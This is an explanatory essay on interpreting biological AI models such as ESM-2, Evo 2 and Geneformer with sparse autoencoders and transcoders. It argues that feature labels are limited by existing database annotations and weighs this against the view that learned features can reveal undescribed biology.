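# Interpreting biological AI models that may know more than we do: how current knowledge limits the explanation of learned features

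## Biological AI models and how their learned features get names

Biological AI models are neural networks trained on large collections of protein sequences, DNA or measurements of single cells. Bonnie Berger and Tristan Bepler introduced the first protein language model in 2018, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. Biologists now use such models to predict protein structures, estimate the effects of mutations and design new molecules. The models' predictions come without explanations, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide. They split the numbers a model computes while making a prediction into simpler parts, called features, and give each feature a biological name.

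The names of learned features come mostly from what biologists have already described. In AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* (May 2026), Darin Tsui and his colleagues at Georgia Tech wrote that current biological knowledge limits how well people can interpret features, so there may be "circuits governing mechanisms that are not yet well-characterized". A circuit is a set of features whose joint activity produces some behaviour of the model. The usual way of naming features could miss such circuits, though the article gives no example of one. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues had already listed the same point among the limitations of their method in February, in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026).

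### The biology that labels refer to

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids. There are 20 kinds, which biologists write as letters, and their order determines the protein's shape and function. InterPro's *Protein families card game* defines a protein family as a group of proteins that share a common ancestor and still resemble one another in function, sequence or structure. A domain is a distinct part of a protein with its own structure or function, and the same domain can appear in otherwise different proteins. For example, globin domains bind or carry oxygen in both human muscle and bean plants.

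The active site of an enzyme is the handful of amino acids where its chemical reaction happens. A motif is a short sequence pattern that evolution has conserved, usually because some function depends on it. For example, protein kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules) carry the motif HRD, which stands for the amino acids histidine, arginine and aspartate.

Curators record such facts in annotation databases. Swiss-Prot describes individual proteins, InterPro merges several classifications of families, domains and sites, and the Gene Ontology lists the processes that genes take part in. None of these databases is complete. To establish a motif by experiment, biologists must first find protein regions that share a function and then align them. By 2025, the main database of short motifs in animals, plants and fungi held only about 350, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional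 Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

Models of cells work with gene expression, the process by which a cell uses the information in a gene to make a working product, usually by copying the gene into RNA and building a protein from the copy. NHGRI's *Gene Expression* compares it to an on/off switch combined with a volume control. A human cell expresses only a fraction of its genes at any time, so biologists can learn a good deal about a cell's type and what it is doing from which genes are active and how strongly.

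### Learning by filling in the blanks

A protein language model learns from sequences alone. During training, a program hides some amino acids at random, and the model assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible amino acids at each hidden position. For example, the program might hide the D of the HRD motif in the kinase stretch GIIHRDLKPDN. If the model gives D a probability of 0.8, the penalty (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) is about 0.22. If it gives D only 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that define it, to lower the average penalty over an enormous number of hidden positions.

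Training doesn't include a definition of a kinase, but a network that has learned the regularities of kinases will do better on the fill-in task. The same is true of patterns that depend on how a protein chain folds. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* describes one sign of this in the ESM-2 family, where performance on the fill-in task predicts the quality of the protein structures obtained from a model.

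Most interpretability work on proteins has used ESM-2, a family of protein language models. The smallest has 8 million parameters, and others have hundreds of millions or billions. ESMC is a newer model from Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation. Biohub (2026) trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences from across the tree of life, and the largest version has 6 billion parameters and 80 layers.

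Evo 2 reads DNA instead of protein. It learned by predicting the next letter in DNA sequences from all domains of life, 9 trillion base pairs in total (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026).

Geneformer and scGPT are single-cell models. Geneformer takes in each cell as a list of genes, ranked by their expression relative to their typical levels. This scaling keeps genes that are active in nearly every cell from filling the top of the list. The model learns to predict hidden genes from the rest of the list. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained Geneformer's recent versions on about 104 million human cells. scGPT was trained on about 33 million cells and takes in expression levels as well as gene identities. All of these are biological foundation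 models, which are large models trained once on unlabelled data and reused for many tasks.

### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every position in the input. The smallest ESM-2 model has six layers, each of which computes 320 numbers per position. Each number is the output of one "neuron", and the obvious way to understand the model would be to find out what each neuron responds to.

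Interpreting individual neurons works badly. In ESM-2, *InterPLM* (2024) found at most 46 neurons per layer that clearly matched a known biological concept, covering 15 concepts in all. When the researchers decomposed the same activations into features, they found up to 2,548 matching features per layer, covering up to 143 concepts.

The standard explanation is superposition. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. In a list of 320 numbers, only 320 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but far more can be at nearly right angles. These directions interfere very little if only a few of them are in use at any one position. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in many directions at once.

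Superposition is still a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared 82,525 Geneformer features with the axes that a standard linear method extracts from the same activations, and found that 99.8 percent of the features aligned with none of them. However, the comparison used only the top 50 axes in each layer, against about 4,600 features per layer, so most features could hardly have aligned with any axis.

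### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, the dictionary. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, give the common form in two equations:

```
h = σ(E x + b_enc)        (encoder, then sparsity rule)
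x̂ = D h + b_dec           (decoder)
```

The activation x is a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E and adds a constant list b_enc, which gives one score for each feature in the dictionary. There are usually many more features than neurons. The sparsity rule σ then sets most scores to zero, which gives h. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of D, then adds the results and another constant list to produce x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x.

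Two sparsity rules are common. With an L1 penalty, σ only removes negative scores, and training charges a price for the total of what remains. With top-k, σ keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no such price. The quantity that training lowers is, in the two cases:

```
L1:      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the values in h)
top-k:   ‖x − x̂‖²
```

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The number λ sets how much the L1 version pays for using features. (In practice many groups add a further term that brings back "dead" features, those that never switch on.)

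A toy case with two neurons and three features illustrates both rules. Let the direction for "zinc-binding site" be (1, 0), for "membrane-crossing helix" (0, 1) and for "kinase active site" (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all constants are zero. Suppose the activation at some position is x = (1.3, 1.5). The first two features score 1.3 and 1.5, and the kinase feature scores 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. Top-k with k = 1 keeps only the kinase feature. The decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584), which gives a small reconstruction loss of 0.112² + 0.084² = 0.0196.

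Under the L1 rule with λ = 0.1, the zinc and helix features together could rebuild x perfectly, with a loss of 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.5) = 0.28. The kinase feature alone has a reconstruction error of 0.0196 and a penalty of 0.198, for a total loss of about 0.218, so training favours the single feature. Someone who looked only at the first neuron, which has the value 1.3, might well have mistaken the position for a zinc-binding site.

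Real dictionaries are far larger. The figures below for ESM-2 and Evo 2 come from a review in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), those for ESMC from Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, and those for the single-cell models from Kendiukhov.

| Model | Sparsity rule | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | L1 penalty | about 10,000 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | top-k | up to 16,384 |
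| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | top-k, 64 active | 16,384 in the most studied version |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | top-k, applied across a batch of inputs | 32,768 |
| Geneformer, 316 million parameters | top-k, 32 active | 4,608 per layer |
| scGPT | top-k, 32 active | 2,048 per layer |

Most biological foundation models have no dictionary. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review from November, counts only a few protein and genomic models that have one.

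Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and that choice affects which features there are to name. In Biohub's example, a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a large one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Features are therefore partly a product of the tool, and the number of features may not match the number of things the model has learned. A dictionary also doesn't capture everything in the model's activations. Kendiukhov's features for Geneformer account for 77 to 85 percent of the variation in activations, depending on the layer. Whatever is in the remainder can't be named because no feature represents it.

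The autoencoder is trained on activations with a sparsity rule and a reconstruction loss, without reference to biology, and people attach meanings to its features afterwards. Onkar Gujral, who led the work at MIT, told MIT News that interpretability turns out to follow from making the representation sparse, even though researchers do not train the autoencoder to be interpretable.

A transcoder has the same three parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of one processing block of the model from that block's input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point.

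Tsui and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder for ESM-2, which predicts each layer's output from features in that layer and earlier ones. This let them connect features into circuits. Their substitute kept the original model's attention parts and recovered 89 percent of its performance at recognising protein families and 82 percent at predicting the effects of mutations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) raises the possibility that a transcoder reaches the right outputs through shortcuts or memorised cases rather than by working as the original does. A correct label for one of its features would then describe the substitute and not ESM-2.

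### From a feature to a label

For example, Tsui and colleagues named feature 1918 in the third layer of that ESM-2 transcoder after the HRD catalytic motif. They searched Swiss-Prot for the ten proteins that activated the feature most strongly and looked at which amino acids activated it. The stretches they display include GIIHRDLKPDN, KIIHRDIKPQN and RIIHRDLKPEN, all from kinases or close relatives. They based the label on the letters these stretches share and on the database entries. The same circuit contains a first-layer feature for the amino acid arginine, and fifth-layer features for two parts of the kinase that handle ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate.

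For single-cell models, researchers inspect the genes that a feature responds to. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that each feature responded to most and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance. One Geneformer feature, whose top genes included the cell-division genes CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, was labeled "cell cycle". The scoring rule determines how close a match must be for a feature to get a label, and some groups have a language model write the labels.

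A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it, either by changing the model's input or by intervening on the feature itself. Tsui and colleagues replaced a tryptophan in the bacterial protein GB1 with another amino acid, and the two features they had labelled as tryptophan detectors switched off. Kendiukhov chose 50 Geneformer features for their rich annotations, switched them off one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median feature, predictions changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the label as for other genes. This is decent evidence that the labels describe something the model uses, at least for richly annotated features.

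Tsui and colleagues also chose the circuits they display partly because annotations were available. That is reasonable for checking a new method against known answers, but it means that published examples come disproportionately from well-described areas of biology and show little about the rest of a dictionary.

### Three senses of "unknown"

Some features match nothing in the database and stay unlabelled. Calling them "unknown biology" could mean quite different things.

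Sometimes a database lacks an annotation for something biologists already know. *InterPLM* describes a feature for the Nudix box, a conserved pattern in certain enzymes. According to Anthropic, the feature responded strongly to a protein, B2GFH1, whose Swiss-Prot entry did not list a Nudix box. The researchers checked the protein's structure and other databases and found the motif listed in InterPro, so the model's response was correct and the Swiss-Prot entry needed an update.

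In other cases the quantity is familiar but its role is new. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, unfold. Features associated with high heat resistance picked out disulfide bonds and other known stabilisers, but also some amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising. Biologists can describe this finding in existing terms, since only the link between an amino acid at a given position and stability would be new, if experiments confirm it.

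A feature is hardest to name when it represents a quantity for which biology has no concept. No database could contain that quantity, and a researcher who looked at the examples that activate the feature most strongly might see no pattern in them. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams et al. (2025) found features in ESM-2 that helped to predict properties of proteins but had no known functional association. Anthropic notes that some of these features predicted expression in CHO cells, the hamster cells in which drug makers grow many protein medicines. Adams et al. hypothesise that such features play a role in unknown mechanisms.

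A learned feature that matches no known annotation may reflect undiscovered biology, but a missing database entry, an overlooked role, or an accident of the training data would look the same at first. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), 98.7 percent of the gene pairs drawn from the models counted as "novel" because no curated interaction database contained them. The pairs came from genes that tend to be active together, and such pairs rarely appear in those databases, so the figure does not show that the models had found new regulatory relationships.

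## The view that current biology limits what can be explained

A feature is a column of numbers, one for each position in each protein. To explain it, a researcher has to compare those numbers with something that already has a meaning, such as a database entry or a structure that biologists have studied. The comparison can only return the best match among these known concepts, or no match. If that is right, an explanation can't go beyond existing knowledge, however much the model has learned.

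A researcher can describe the sequence pattern that activates a feature without knowing what the pattern means biologically. If nobody had ever studied kinases, a researcher who looked at the proteins that activate the HRD feature found by Tsui and colleagues would still see the same three letters in them, but wouldn't know what the letters do. Biochemists learned from work on the enzymes themselves that the motif sits in the loop where a kinase binds the protein it is about to modify, and the feature's activations don't contain that fact.

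### How InterPLM matches features to known concepts

The best-documented case of matching against a list is *InterPLM*, by Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University. They took 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, each shorter than 1,024 amino acids, and used the database entries to mark whether each concept applied at each position (for example, whether the position was inside a zinc finger or part of an active site). They used half of the proteins to find matches and the other half to check them. They kept only concepts that occurred in more than 10 separate domains, or covered more than 1,500 amino acids, in the first half, which left 433 concepts.

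Activations come in degrees and the marks don't, so the researchers had to decide how strongly a feature must respond to count as "on". They scaled each feature so that its highest value was 1 and tried five thresholds: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each pair of a feature and a concept, they kept whichever threshold gave the best score. The score is a variant of F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall:

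```
precision = active positions inside the concept / all active positions
recall    = domains with at least one active position / all domains of the concept
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision here counts single amino acids and recall counts whole domains, because features are often much narrower than annotations. Feature 7653, for example, responds to two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes. Its activations on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test data were all correct, but the annotated domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall per amino acid was only 0.011. Counting recall per domain raises it to 1.0 and raises the feature's F1 from about 0.02 to 1.0.

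A feature and a concept counted as a match if their F1 was above 0.5 in both the first half of the data and the held-out half. This is a fairly loose standard. If a feature responds at least once in every domain of a concept, its recall is 1, and a precision just above one third is enough to pass. So nearly two thirds of the positions where the feature responds can lie outside the concept it is named after.

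### How much of the dictionary gets a name

In the layer with the most matches, 2,548 of the 10,240 features (25 percent) passed, leaving 7,692 unmatched. Across layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20 percent of the features. A 2026 review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 matched features instead of 2,548, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The lower number, which may come from a later version of *InterPLM*, would raise the unmatched share only from 75 to 77 percent.

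The 143 matched concepts are a third of the 433 on the list. Biologists have the other 290 concepts, but the small ESM-2 model or its dictionary lacks a clean feature for them, so a missing match is not always due to a gap in biological knowledge.

More concepts had a matching feature in a larger model. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same kind of scoring to ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, using 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and dictionaries of 20,480 features. In the small model, 72 or 95 concepts had a matching feature, depending on the type of autoencoder. In the large model, 233 concepts (48.9 percent) had one with both types. Coverage in the large model was about 76 percent for domains but only 14 to 16 percent for short motifs.

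The 49 percent is a share of the database's concepts, not of the dictionary's features, so it does not mean that half of the model has been explained. Parsan and colleagues found at most 2,677 matching pairs in the 3-billion-parameter model. Even if every pair involved a different feature, that would be 13 percent of the dictionary. A bigger model can therefore recover much more of known biology while the great majority of its features remain unnamed.

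The names are also coarse. If *InterPLM*'s two maxima come from the same layer, each matched concept covers about 18 features on average. In one cluster, three features respond to slightly different spots in and around the catalytic loop of kinases. An annotation that marks the whole kinase domain doesn't distinguish between them.

The list is also narrower than what biologists know. Swiss-Prot records membrane-spanning regions, DNA-binding regions and the reactions that enzymes catalyse, but *InterPLM* left these fields out of the matching. Simon and Zou found three unmatched features that respond to particular sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars, and recognised this from examples and descriptions written by a language model. Anyone who holds the view must therefore concede that "unmatched" here only means "not on this list of 433". But the researchers could name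 the cluster only because glycosyltransferases were already a familiar family, so they were still relying on existing knowledge when they looked beyond the list.

### What happens to a feature for something undescribed

An invented example shows how the scoring treats a good feature for an undescribed motif. Suppose the test proteins contain 100 annotated copper-binding domains and 150 "latches", a real structural motif that no biologist has described. One feature in the dictionary detects copper-binding sites. Another detects latches, and is active at two positions in each latch, 300 in total, and nowhere else. The database has no entry for latches, so the researcher can only compare the latch feature with annotated concepts such as copper binding.

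| Compared with "copper-binding domain" | Active positions | Of these, in copper domains | Domains touched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper feature | 220 | 200 | 90 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Latch feature, if latches rarely occur in copper domains | 300 | 6 | 3 of 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Latch feature, if half of all latches occur in copper domains | 300 | 150 | 75 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

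If latches rarely occur in copper domains, the latch feature scores 0.02 and stays unlabelled, indistinguishable from a feature that responds to noise. If half of the latches occur in copper domains, it scores 0.60, passes the cut-off and goes into the results as a copper-binding feature. It would have scored 1.0 in both cases if there had been a latch annotation to compare it with.

Choosing the best-scoring threshold can make the wrong name look better. Suppose the latch feature responds most strongly to latches in copper domains. At a threshold of 0.8, perhaps only 120 positions remain active, 108 of them in 54 copper domains. Precision is 0.90, recall 0.54 and F1 about 0.68. The procedure selects this threshold, which excludes most of the positions that showed the feature was responding to something other than copper.

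A similar case appears in *InterPLM*, where three features in one cluster all received the label "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", after a family of proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria whose chain forms a barrel. The label fits one of them well, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to many kinds of beta barrel and scored 0.793 and 0.611. They presumably received the label because the list had nothing closer. If the lowest-scoring feature was active on every receptor barrel, its precision was 0.44, so more than half of its active positions were somewhere else. Simon and Zou noticed the problem because they looked at the structures and beta barrels are a well-known shape. They could not have recognised a latch in the same way, because biologists had not yet described one.

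### Matches by accident

Each dictionary in *InterPLM* has 10,240 features. Comparing them all with 433 concepts gives about 4.4 million pairs per layer, and scoring each pair at the five thresholds gives about 22 million scores. With this many comparisons, even very unlikely matches can occur by chance. If one pair in 100,000 passed the cut-off by chance, a layer would have about 44 false labels. The risk is highest for concepts near the minimum size. For a concept with 12 domains, a feature that is active at only 10 positions can pass with six chance hits in six different domains (precision 0.6, recall 0.5, F1 0.55).

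The held-out half removes most of these accidental matches, because a pair would have to match by chance in both halves. Simon and Zou also repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled parameters. None of that copy's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids. I think this is strong evidence that the 2,548 matches did not result from the size of the search.

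Neither check helps with the latch, because its overlap with copper domains would recur in any sample of proteins. Simon and Zou also split their proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in both halves, and a coincidence shared by a whole protein family would pass in both. Raising the cut-off would remove some of these wrong names, but it would also leave more features unlabelled.

### Starting from the concept

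Evo 2 processes DNA, and neither a biologist nor a language model can tell much from looking at a stretch of nucleotides. Its researchers therefore also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a concept that a good DNA model should have learned, such as "coding region" (DNA that encodes a protein), and looking for the features that distinguish it.

To search for features, the researchers compute all 32,768 feature activations at every position in a long piece of DNA. For each feature, they subtract the average activation over the non-coding positions from the average over the coding positions. The features with the largest differences are the candidates, which the researchers then check with F1 scores.

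The subtraction matters because the most active features may have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the DNA comes from a bacterium, and a feature for bacterial DNA averages 5.0 in coding regions and 4.9 elsewhere, while a feature for coding regions averages 2.0 and 0.1. The bacterial feature is more active in coding regions, but the coding feature ranks higher by difference, with 1.9 against 0.1.

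Suppose another feature represents an undescribed element that is equally common in coding and non-coding DNA, and its average is 0.8 in both. The difference is zero, so this search would never find it. A search for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches might miss it too. Finding it this way would require sorting positions by whether they contain the element, which only someone who already had the concept could do. The method is good at establishing whether a model has learned a particular thing, and it avoids scoring millions of pairs, but what it finds depends on what people think to look for.

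### Building the annotations into training

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, went a step further and used annotations to shape the features themselves. Their complaint about ordinary sparse autoencoders is that one feature often mixes several concepts. They worked with the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 and divided the dictionary into "defined" features, each reserved for one known concept, and "unknown" features, which were free to represent anything else. Most of the concepts came from the Gene Ontology. Training then lowers a sum of three terms:

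```
‖x − x̂‖²  +  annotation error  +  ontology error
```

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss. A small predictor sets the directions of the defined features, and the annotation error is large when it gets a protein's recorded functions wrong. The ontology error penalises directions that break the logical relations between concepts, such as iron binding being a kind of metal binding.

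The gain is in how well the features match biology. Liu and colleagues tested how well different methods predict protein functions, using AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over three datasets, *ProtSAE* scored 0.797 and an ordinary top-k autoencoder scored 0.565. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, scored 0.751. The probe did better than *ProtSAE* on the area under the precision-recall curve, scoring 0.522 against 0.487. *ProtSAE* would be expected to score close to the probe, because its predictor is itself a linear probe.

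Without intervention, the autoencoder rebuilt activations mostly from the unknown features and made little use of the defined ones. Liu and colleagues therefore forced a defined feature to switch on whenever the predictor gave its concept a probability above one half. They also stopped the reconstruction loss from adjusting the predictor. When they lifted this restriction, reconstruction improved slightly but AUC fell dramatically. Even with the restriction, *ProtSAE* reconstructs activations about as well as other autoencoders. But the experiment suggests that the directions that best fit biologists' concepts differ slightly from those that best describe the model's activations.

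For anyone hoping to learn new biology, the larger drawback is that a defined feature can only represent a concept that somebody supplied. Mistakes in the database also become part of the training target. If a protein has a function that its entry doesn't list, as with the missing Nudix annotation, training penalises the predictor for predicting that function. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* makes a similar objection to older motif-finding programs, which learn from curated collections and inherit their biases. In *ProtSAE*, anything undescribed has to be represented by the unknown features, which are as hard to name as before.

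### ProtoMech and its unnamed features

Matching, concept-first search and *ProtSAE* all deal with features one at a time. ProtoMech, the method of Tsui and colleagues, connects features into circuits. Its results show the difference between recovering what a model computes and explaining what the computation means, which are easy to confuse.

If a_1, a_2 and so on are the features in each layer, ProtoMech's cross-layer transcoder estimates the output of layer ℓ's processing block as:

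```
ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ + b_ℓ
```

Each W is a matrix that carries the features of one layer forward to another. The smallest ESM-2 model has six layers, so the transcoder needs 21 of these matrices. This is why it has about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the model it describes. The links across layers seem to justify the extra parameters. On recognising protein families, the full transcoder scored an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for a version that treats each layer separately.

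To find a circuit, Tsui and colleagues train a classifier on ESM-2's final output, for example to recognise members of one protein family. They then estimate how much each transcoder feature contributes to the classifier's answer and add features, most important first, until the set recovers at least 70 percent of the original performance. Circuits for protein families averaged 150 features, 0.8 percent of those available, and recovered 79 percent of performance on average. Circuits for predicting the effects of mutations averaged 167 features and recovered 74 percent. The small number of features is more informative than the recovery figures, which partly reflect the stopping rule because the search ends soon after 70 percent.

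Besides its arginine, HRD and ATP features, the kinase circuit has a last-layer feature for the amino acid serine. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the model may be detecting the serine involved in phosphorylation, since their example protein is a serine/threonine kinase.

The second circuit concerns proteins that bind NADP+, a molecule that helps carry electrons in cells. The example is STEAP3, which transfers electrons to iron. A first-layer feature responds to phenylalanine, an amino acid found in the binding sites. It feeds a fourth-layer feature for the Rossmann fold, a common arrangement of strands and helices that holds NADP+. A fifth-layer feature then narrows this to the binding pockets within the fold. Another fifth-layer feature detects binding sites for NADP+ and the related molecule FAD. Phenylalanine appears again in the last layer.

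Both circuits read like a textbook account, but each diagram names only five features, while the average family circuit has 150. The performance figures are for all the features in a circuit, most of which have no published label. Features can still be useful without a label. Tsui and colleagues amplified features in their circuits to design new protein variants, and in 71 percent of comparisons these scored higher than variants from the layer-by-layer version, though the scores came from a neural network rather than laboratory tests. The bottleneck in this work is therefore identifying what the features represent, rather than extracting or using them.

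Tsui and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of current biology and partly to labour, since they interpret circuits by hand. More people or automation would speed up the work, but it is much less clear that either would make up for missing biological knowledge. This gap may matter more as the method spreads to models that generate proteins. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends cross-layer transcoders to ProGen3. Generative models of this kind can produce sequences with properties not seen in nature, whereas annotation databases mostly describe natural proteins.

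### Matching as a check on the method

One could reply that database matching is meant to test the method on known cases before anyone trusts it on unknown ones, not to explain every feature. Simon and Zou needed known concepts to show that features are easier to interpret than neurons, and that the matches disappear when the model's parameters are shuffled. They describe their measures as only approximations of a model's true biological interpretability, and they call for systematic study of the features that match nothing.

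This reply is right about the purpose of the scores, so finding that 75 percent of features are unmatched doesn't count against sparse autoencoders. But the reply doesn't refute the claim that current biology limits what can be explained. A chemist's instrument can measure a new sample because its units still apply, whereas a matching procedure can only give a feature a name that is already on its list.

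*InterPLM* also used matches to known biology to choose its autoencoders, as well as to check their features. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer, with different settings, and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot concepts. This was sensible, since they had no score for undescribed biology, but it meant that known biology helped decide which features were available to study. They could have rejected an autoencoder with a cleaner feature for something like the latch in favor of one with a better feature for zinc fingers.

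## The view that a model's features can reveal unknown biology

Researchers can compare a feature with a new measurement instead of database entries. For example, they can test whether the feature predicts that a cell will succeed in producing a given protein, without knowing the reason for the result beforehand. People who hope to learn biology from models rely on these comparisons. They think models have picked up regularities that biologists have missed, and that interpretability can reveal them.

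Anthropic made the case briefly in its 2025 review, which likens interpretability to a microscope. To predict biological data well, a model has to develop some understanding of the data, and people may be able to extract that understanding. Anthropic traces the idea to something that Chris Olah, one of its interpretability researchers, wrote in 2015. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards a model for capturing real structure in its data, whether or not anyone has described that structure.
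2. Sparse features separate the structure into parts that people can examine one at a time.
3. A person can recognise a pattern in a feature's examples before having a name for it.

### How well the steps hold up

Training would reward a model for detecting the invented "latch", the structural motif that no biologist has described. Suppose that nine latches in ten have the amino acid glycine at a fixed place. A model that can't recognise latches can do little better there than give glycine its overall frequency, about 7 percent, as a probability. When the hidden letter is glycine, its penalty is −ln 0.07, or about 2.7. A model that recognises latches can give glycine a probability of 0.9, which reduces the penalty to about 0.1. These penalties don't depend on whether Swiss-Prot lists latches.

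However, training rewards anything that helps prediction, including patterns that are not mechanisms in the cell. For example, proteins resemble one another because they share ancestors, and some organisms appear in the databases far more often than others because more people study them. A model can use both patterns to improve its predictions.

The evidence for the second step comes partly from simulations, where researchers know the right answer. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?*, generated data from hidden variables, trained a model on the data, and looked for the variables in what it had learned. The model had captured them in superposition, and a sparse autoencoder recovered them to some extent. Schuster also found that the superpositions can't be identified if the variables are unknown, as they usually are in biology. It is then hard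 to tell which of the autoencoder's features correspond to real variables. On real single-cell data, the autoencoder found processes that biologists already knew, such as carbon dioxide transport and ion homeostasis.

Biologists routinely recognise patterns they have no name for. Protein databases contain many "domains of unknown function", conserved stretches that biologists catalogued before anyone knew what they did. A biologist who lined up twenty proteins that activate the latch feature would see the same few amino acids at the same spacing, and could call the pattern "motif 12" for now. Chess grandmasters have similarly learned concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero.

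Human ratings of features from ESM-2 also support this step. According to Deep Paper, a website that summarises research papers, Adams et al. had experts rate autoencoder features and raw neurons in a blinded study. The experts judged roughly 80 percent of the features interpretable, but very few of the neurons. In *InterPLM*'s best layer, only 25 percent of the features matched a database concept. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that experts can see a pattern in many features that match no database concept. A pattern that is clear to an expert may still not be new or important.

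### Looking for a concept without knowing which one

The most developed defence of discovery with sparse autoencoders is *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), a position paper that mostly concerns language models. In it, Peng, Movva and colleagues set out to explain why the method had done badly in some large tests and well elsewhere. One of those large tests had 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activations directly. In another test, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including asking a language model whether a text contained the concept. Prompting also worked better than turning up a feature for making a model write about something specific.

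In all of these tasks the researcher chose the concept first. Peng and colleagues call this acting on known concepts, and point out that features are at a disadvantage there. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a researcher who already knows what to look for loses some of it by using the features. A dictionary of features is valuable when the researcher can't say in advance which concept matters, because it provides a manageable list of candidates.

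The researchers' main example concerns news headlines and the number of clicks each received. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, kept the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe what those features responded to. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines about X get more clicks". The procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models and direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

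The hypotheses can also be checked without the feature. Someone can mark every headline that fits the description and test whether those headlines got more clicks. This partly addresses the worry about wrong names. Suppose a researcher had mislabelled the latch feature "copper-binding site", and latches were what predicted some outcome. The actual copper-binding sites would then predict the outcome less well than the feature did, so the researcher would know there was a problem.

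But the check can only start once a description exists. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in ordinary language, and call it "unknown" if the researcher couldn't specify it beforehand. In their example, everybody understands surprise, but a researcher might not have known that it predicts clicks. Their distinction therefore supports a strong case for using features to find new roles for familiar concepts, but gives much less reason to expect concepts that biology lacks. The paper's only discussion of biology itself is a few sentences about other people's work.

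### Finding what the databases left out

In the simplest case of a model's features correcting the record, *InterPLM*'s feature f/939 responded to B2GFH1, a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry was missing its Nudix box. The matching score would have counted this response as an error. Anthropic reports that the researchers found several such false positives that were really due to missing annotations.

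This helps curators, and it shows that a feature can be right even when it disagrees with the database used to check it. But it isn't new biology, because biologists had already described the Nudix box and another database already listed it for this protein.

A feature of the DNA model Evo 2 went somewhat further. The company Goodfire and the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that built the model, trained autoencoders on several of its layers. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) explains that they focused on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first look. They took half the training DNA from bacteria and similar organisms and half from organisms such as animals and plants, to get both specialised and general features.

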